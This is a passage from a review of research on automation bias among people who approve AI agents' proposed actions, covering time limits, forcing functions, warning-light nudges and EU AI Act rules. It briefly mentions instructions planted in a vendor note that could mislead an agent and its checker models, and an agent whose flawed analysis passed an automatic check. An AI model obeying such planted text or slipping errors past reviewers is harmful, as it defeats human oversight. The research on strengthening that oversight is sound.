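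The same review reports that two other studies did not find this. In one, 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced ones were told either to consider each case carefully or to imagine a busy emergency department, with less time allowed. The students in the premature-closure experiment were also told to imagine a busy emergency room. In the other, *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, how the researchers framed a case changed whether emergency physicians named a particular diagnosis, but time pressure did not.

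In *The PERFORM Study*, residents in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73.2% of questions correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one. The scores of AI language models, which time pressure should not affect, also fell, from 76.9% to 67.5%, so the timed questions were probably harder. The researchers used that drop to adjust the residents' timed score up to 56.5%. By that estimate, the time limit lowered the residents' score by about 17 points, and harder questions accounted for the other seven.

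The results may be mixed because a time limit hurts most when people still have to find the evidence, though these experiments did not test that explanation. A short written case puts everything on the page, and an experienced doctor may recognise the disease within seconds. Someone who has to search several files could miss more evidence with every minute taken away. If so, a reviewer who reads in the prompt that the attachment contains raw invoice rows could decide well in ten seconds, but one who has to open the file and trace its source could not.

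Interruptions, which are common in heavy workloads, seem to slow people down more than they reduce accuracy. In one of three experiments in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, interrupted participants took longer to diagnose cases but were no less accurate. They could make up for the interruption by taking longer, which a reviewer facing a deadline cannot do.

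### Time limits for an agent's reviewer

The experiments on agent review described earlier varied the content and number of the prompts, but not how long reviewers had to answer. We can therefore only guess how a deadline affects approvals, based on studies in medicine and studies of online volunteers.

A direct test would vary the pressures separately. Researchers could randomly assign each prompt a limit of 10, 30 or 90 seconds and each reviewer a load of five or fifty prompts an hour. To study speed that reviewers choose themselves, they could set no limit and let some reviewers leave as soon as they finish while others must stay for the whole session. Those who can leave early have a reason to hurry that is unrelated to the case.

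Each condition would need both good and bad proposals, so that the researchers could tell a loss of sensitivity from a shift in criterion. Some of the bad proposals should have flaws that are visible in the prompt, and others should have flaws that appear only in the log, which a short time limit ought to make harder to catch. With a ten-second limit, many reviewers would probably not finish reading, since half of the decisions with the fullest interface in Hossain and colleagues' study took 33 seconds or more.

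The researchers would also have to decide what happens when a prompt expires. If an expired prompt counts as a refusal, a short time limit could lower the unsafe approval rate without improving anyone's judgment. They should therefore report expired prompts separately from reviewers' decisions.

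## Remedies that have been tested

Some remedies, such as training and warnings, are meant to change the reviewer. Others change how the decision is made, for example by having reviewers form their own judgment first, or change what reviewers see. Researchers have tested a few remedies on agents' proposed actions, such as the approval interfaces and permission rules described earlier. Most other tests involve doctors or online volunteers who received AI advice, so applying the results to people who review agents' actions is an inference.

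A general warning applies equally to good and bad proposals, so its most direct effect is to make people refuse more of both. A lower threshold for refusal alone would more than double refusals of good proposals, by the earlier estimate from Hossain and colleagues' data. To help reviewers tell the two apart, a remedy has to give them evidence about the particular proposal or get them to look for it.

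### Teaching people about biases

Some medical educators teach students to recognise common biases in their own reasoning. A reviewer with this training might read "totals match the ledger", notice the temptation to stop there, and open report.csv.

Norman sees little evidence that such teaching reduces diagnostic errors, citing a 2012 review by Mark Graber and colleagues. As described earlier, Kahneman thinks biases are hard to train away, and Al Essa and colleagues think the errors come from missing knowledge. Both views are also reasons to expect little from such teaching.

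The teaching also depends on people being able to recognise a bias. The physicians in Zwaan and colleagues' study agreed on which biases a case contained hardly more often than they would by chance. Norman was one of the researchers, so the study isn't independent support for his view.

Teaching people about biases could help with any task. Mamede and colleagues' work suggests that teaching people about particular diseases protects them from bias, but that knowledge doesn't transfer. Someone who reviews an agent's invoices and its travel bookings would need to learn both subjects. The "little evidence" of a benefit from teaching about biases doesn't rule one out, especially if few trials were large enough to find it.

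A fair test would randomly assign reviewers to a course on biases, an equally long lesson on how their agent fails, or neither, and then have them review good and bad proposals some weeks later. The trial of physicians with 20 hours of AI training can't show whether that training helped, because it had no untrained group.

Warnings and checklists cost less than courses, but the evidence for them is no better. The clinicians in Bergomi and colleagues' study accepted most of the AI's wrong predictions, even though they had been warned that some predictions would be wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' list of requirements did not help people catch more wrong answers.

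### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that require a person to think before accepting a machine's answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. For example, a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions, with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, and a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave suggestions and was wrong on a quarter of the questions. In one design, people decided first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these with ordinary designs that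 showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| Correct choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions where the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The last row is calculated here from the other two. When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. That recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. Overall accuracy barely changed, apparently because people also followed fewer of the AI's correct suggestions.

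If following the AI counts as approving its suggestion, d' rises from about 0.2 to 0.5 and c falls from about 0.5 to 0.2. Forcing therefore seems to have made people slightly better at telling good suggestions from bad and more willing to disagree with the AI. The five-point loss on correct suggestions is small enough to be chance, but if it is real, it matters more as the AI improves. If the AI were wrong once in 20 questions, the same changes would lower average accuracy by nearly four points. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if following a bad suggestion did more than five times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

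The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show whether judging first works better than waiting. For someone who reviews agents, a 30-second wait on each of 100 prompts would add 50 minutes to the day.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among those who scored high, forcing cut the rate of following wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think hard and could widen the gap between the two groups.

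That conclusion is less certain than it looks, because the gains of 20 and 13 points are too close, given their margins of error, to show that one group gained more. Both groups also improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, one from 8% to 29% and the other from 9% to 26%.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). People with a high need for cognition also trusted the forcing designs less and were less keen to use them, although they clearly benefited. Across all the designs, people handled the AI's mistakes best with the systems they liked and trusted least. A company that chose an approval interface by user ratings could therefore pick one that helps reviewers catch fewer errors. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is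 likely to change the decision.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition, which fits Buçinca and colleagues' concern. Judging first also had mixed effects in the studies of radiologists and doctors described earlier. Perhaps forcing helps mainly when people know enough to form a useful first opinion, though these studies were not designed to test that.

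### Questions about an agent's plan

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to agent review. In the study, 214 people recruited online reviewed AI-written plans for five writing tasks, along with the drafts that followed from the plans. Three of the plans each contained one planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

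One group answered questions about what the plan assumed. Another chose the plan's most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. In the invoice case, one question about assumptions might be whether the plan assumes that the auditor is allowed to see everything in report.csv.

People who answered the assumptions questions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who answered the what-if questions accepted the most. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no questions. The paper claims that the assumptions questions reduced overreliance, but the raw comparison supports this only relative to the what-if questions.

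A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between tasks and people, seems to contradict the first. It found that the assumptions questions more than halved the odds of an accurate judgement compared with no questions. But in the same analysis flawed drafts appear easier to judge than sound ones, the reverse of the raw figures, so the researchers may have swapped accurate and inaccurate judgements by mistake. If so, the assumptions questions more than halved the odds of an inaccurate judgement, which would be good evidence for them.

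Dropouts make the result harder to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in rotation, so the groups should have started out about the same size. But 60 people finished in the group without questions and 45 in the assumptions group, so about a quarter or more of the assumptions group dropped out. Those who stayed may have been more patient reviewers to begin with.

The questions did not significantly raise participants' reported overall workload. People rated the assumptions and what-if questions as more helpful together than alone, although accuracy was highest with the assumptions questions alone. In separate interviews, six of 12 people preferred the assumptions questions, four preferred the what-if questions and one preferred no questions.

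A language model wrote the questions about assumptions. If an agent wrote the questions about its own plan, it could leave out an assumption it had got wrong. A company could instead write standard questions for each kind of action, such as "What is in this file that the recipient shouldn't see?"

### Explanations and traffic lights

Explaining an AI's advice can reduce overreliance, but it can also make wrong advice more persuasive. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. The consequence-based approval interface that Hossain and colleagues tested is promising because it makes checking easier by showing the restriction and the action's effect side by side. When Recchia and colleagues showed people arguments for both answers, people moved less towards the AI's answer,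 but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

The form of an explanation can also matter. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases with AI help. Explanations that gave step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while explanations that listed possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

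The best-known attempt to warn people about particular cases is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted significant errors in three of the recommendations.

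Half the physicians also got a nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. They saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on standard medical tests, which was meant to set realistic expectations. Each recommendation also came with a numerical rating and a coloured light, based on the average confidence of three AI models. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The graders did not know which group each answer came from.

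The score averages all six cases. If the nudge helped only on the three with planted errors, the gain there was about 15 points. In the group's earlier trial, planted errors in half the cases had lowered the overall score by 14 points, so the nudge may recover about half of such a loss. This comparison is loose, because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and may have used different cases.

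The nudge takes physicians little time, since they only have to glance at a colour, but it requires three extra AI assessments per recommendation. The trial can't show which part of the nudge worked, because physicians got both parts or neither. The light could help them tell good recommendations from bad ones. The general accuracy figure was the same in every case, so it could help with this only by prompting them to look harder.

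Nudges that work in a small pilot don't always work in a larger trial. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes six nudges built into clinics' electronic health records to help clinicians follow guidelines for treating older adults with diabetes. Adherence rose by about 5.1 points in a pilot at two clinics, but a larger randomised trial found no effect.

### When the light is wrong

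The light gives the physician a second piece of advice, which can also be wrong. According to the trial's registry record, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average of their ratings set the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

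Two of the three models came from other companies, but the third, GPT-5.1, was rating advice from ChatGPT-5.1. A model often fails to catch its own mistakes. The planted errors hid this weakness because the researchers had written them. The light might therefore work less well in ordinary use, when the mistakes are the model's own.

Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 75%, and two models give a recommendation a confidence rating of 100% while the third gives it 40%. The average is 80%, so the light is orange. Showing the lowest rating would reveal the disagreement but would also produce more false alarms.

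A missing warning can do harm if people take it as reassurance. Suppose a doctor without a warning light would catch 40 of 100 flawed recommendations. With the light, the doctor catches 90% of the flawed recommendations it marks red, but relaxes about the others and catches only 10% of them.

| Share of flawed recommendations marked red | Caught among those marked red | Caught among the others | Total caught |
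|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| 50% | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| 30% | 27 | 7 | 34 |

With these invented figures, the light does more harm than good if it marks fewer than about 38% of the flawed recommendations. The prescribing experiment described earlier did find harm from missed warnings, as students missed more errors when the software failed to give an alert than when they had no software.

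Qazi and colleagues suggest that the nudge could preserve clinical judgement, but a physician who just followed the light would also have scored higher. To tell judgement from obedience, researchers would need to show some physicians a reassuring light on flawed advice and a red one on sound advice. Those physicians should still catch more errors than colleagues who had no light if the nudge had improved their judgement, and fewer if it had only moved their reliance from ChatGPT to the light. Testing them again later without the light would show whether they had learned anything.

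Getting reviewers to rely on a better source can still be worthwhile. The best source would be one the agent cannot influence. A program that opens report.csv and finds individual invoice rows is a better basis for a red light than three language models reading the agent's account, because the instructions planted in the vendor's note might mislead the models too.

### Proposals that still need tests

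Mitchell and colleagues propose a broad set of measures for people who oversee agents. Some deliberately slow reviewers down, for example by having them record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer "what evidence would change your mind?" before a risky approval. The experiments with forcing give these some indirect support.

Rotating reviewers between tasks is meant to limit fatigue, and regular practice without AI is meant to preserve their skills. In the endoscopy study, doctors found fewer growths after AI support became routine, which suggests that skills can fade, but the study did not test whether practice restores them. Practice also requires reviewers to do by hand some of the work that the agent was supposed to save them.

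Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors among an agent's proposals to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's swapped-command experiment used a similar method and showed how much it can reveal. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making bad proposals less rare, though this is only a guess based on the blood-cell study. But reviewers could learn to spot the planted errors and ignore the real ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure of good oversight can stop being useful once it becomes a target.

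Another proposed remedy is to choose reviewers who do not benefit from an approval. This is sensible for a bank that assigns staff to oversee an agent, but impractical for people who use agents for their own work, because they want the job finished.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent asks permission to act. This difference is a good reason to worry, but it does not show that the proposed measures would work.

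*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. According to the report, effective oversight requires people to know what the agent can and can't do, observe what it does, control what it may do, and intervene in time. Passi and Singh argue that intervention depends on the other three, but that developers tend to neglect knowledge and observation because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

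One of their examples shows why checking the result is not enough. Scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged those, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The scientists found the mistake only when they examined the agent's steps.

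Another example involves an easier check. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so on a simple graph of their positions, one line should rise as the other falls. A researcher could use the graph to see whether the analysis still matched a walking fly. But the graph can look plausible even when the agent has attached every label to the wrong video frame, which can happen when it moves data between a program that counts from zero and one that counts from one.

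These cases show what a reviewer may need, but not how often the four components prevent errors. The scientists were testing agents and examining finished runs, not approving actions as the agents proposed them. Samir Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell, so the two sets of proposals are not independent.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act includes a remedy for automation bias. It requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as certain safety components and systems used in education and asylum. Companies that provide these systems must enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, override it and intervene.

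These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that reconciles invoices probably would not.

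Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find it odd that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. Overseers are also prone to others, such as confirmation bias and algorithm aversion, an excessive reluctance to rely on a machine. The Act's legislative history does not explain the choice. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, the Act is the first EU law to explicitly name a cognitive bias.

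A warning that names only over-reliance pushes people towards rejecting the machine's output, which helps if they defer too much but hurts if they already ignore good advice. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial scored well below the AI they could consult, so they needed to rely on it more.

Laux and Ruschemeier also think the duty concerning automation bias falls on the wrong party, or at least should not fall on that party alone. Only the provider has to enable awareness of the bias, but the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system, which sets the workload, deadlines and incentives. That organisation's duty is to appoint competent overseers. The provider's duty would also be hard to enforce, because showing that an overseer was biased often requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

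They propose that the technical standards for complying with the Act should refer to current research on automation bias and hold both parties responsible. They also ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself as a risk, since awareness may not reduce it. The evidence on warnings and training supports that doubt. A provider might satisfy the Act's wording with a paragraph in the manual, but a design that makes the relevant evidence easy to check would probably help overseers more.
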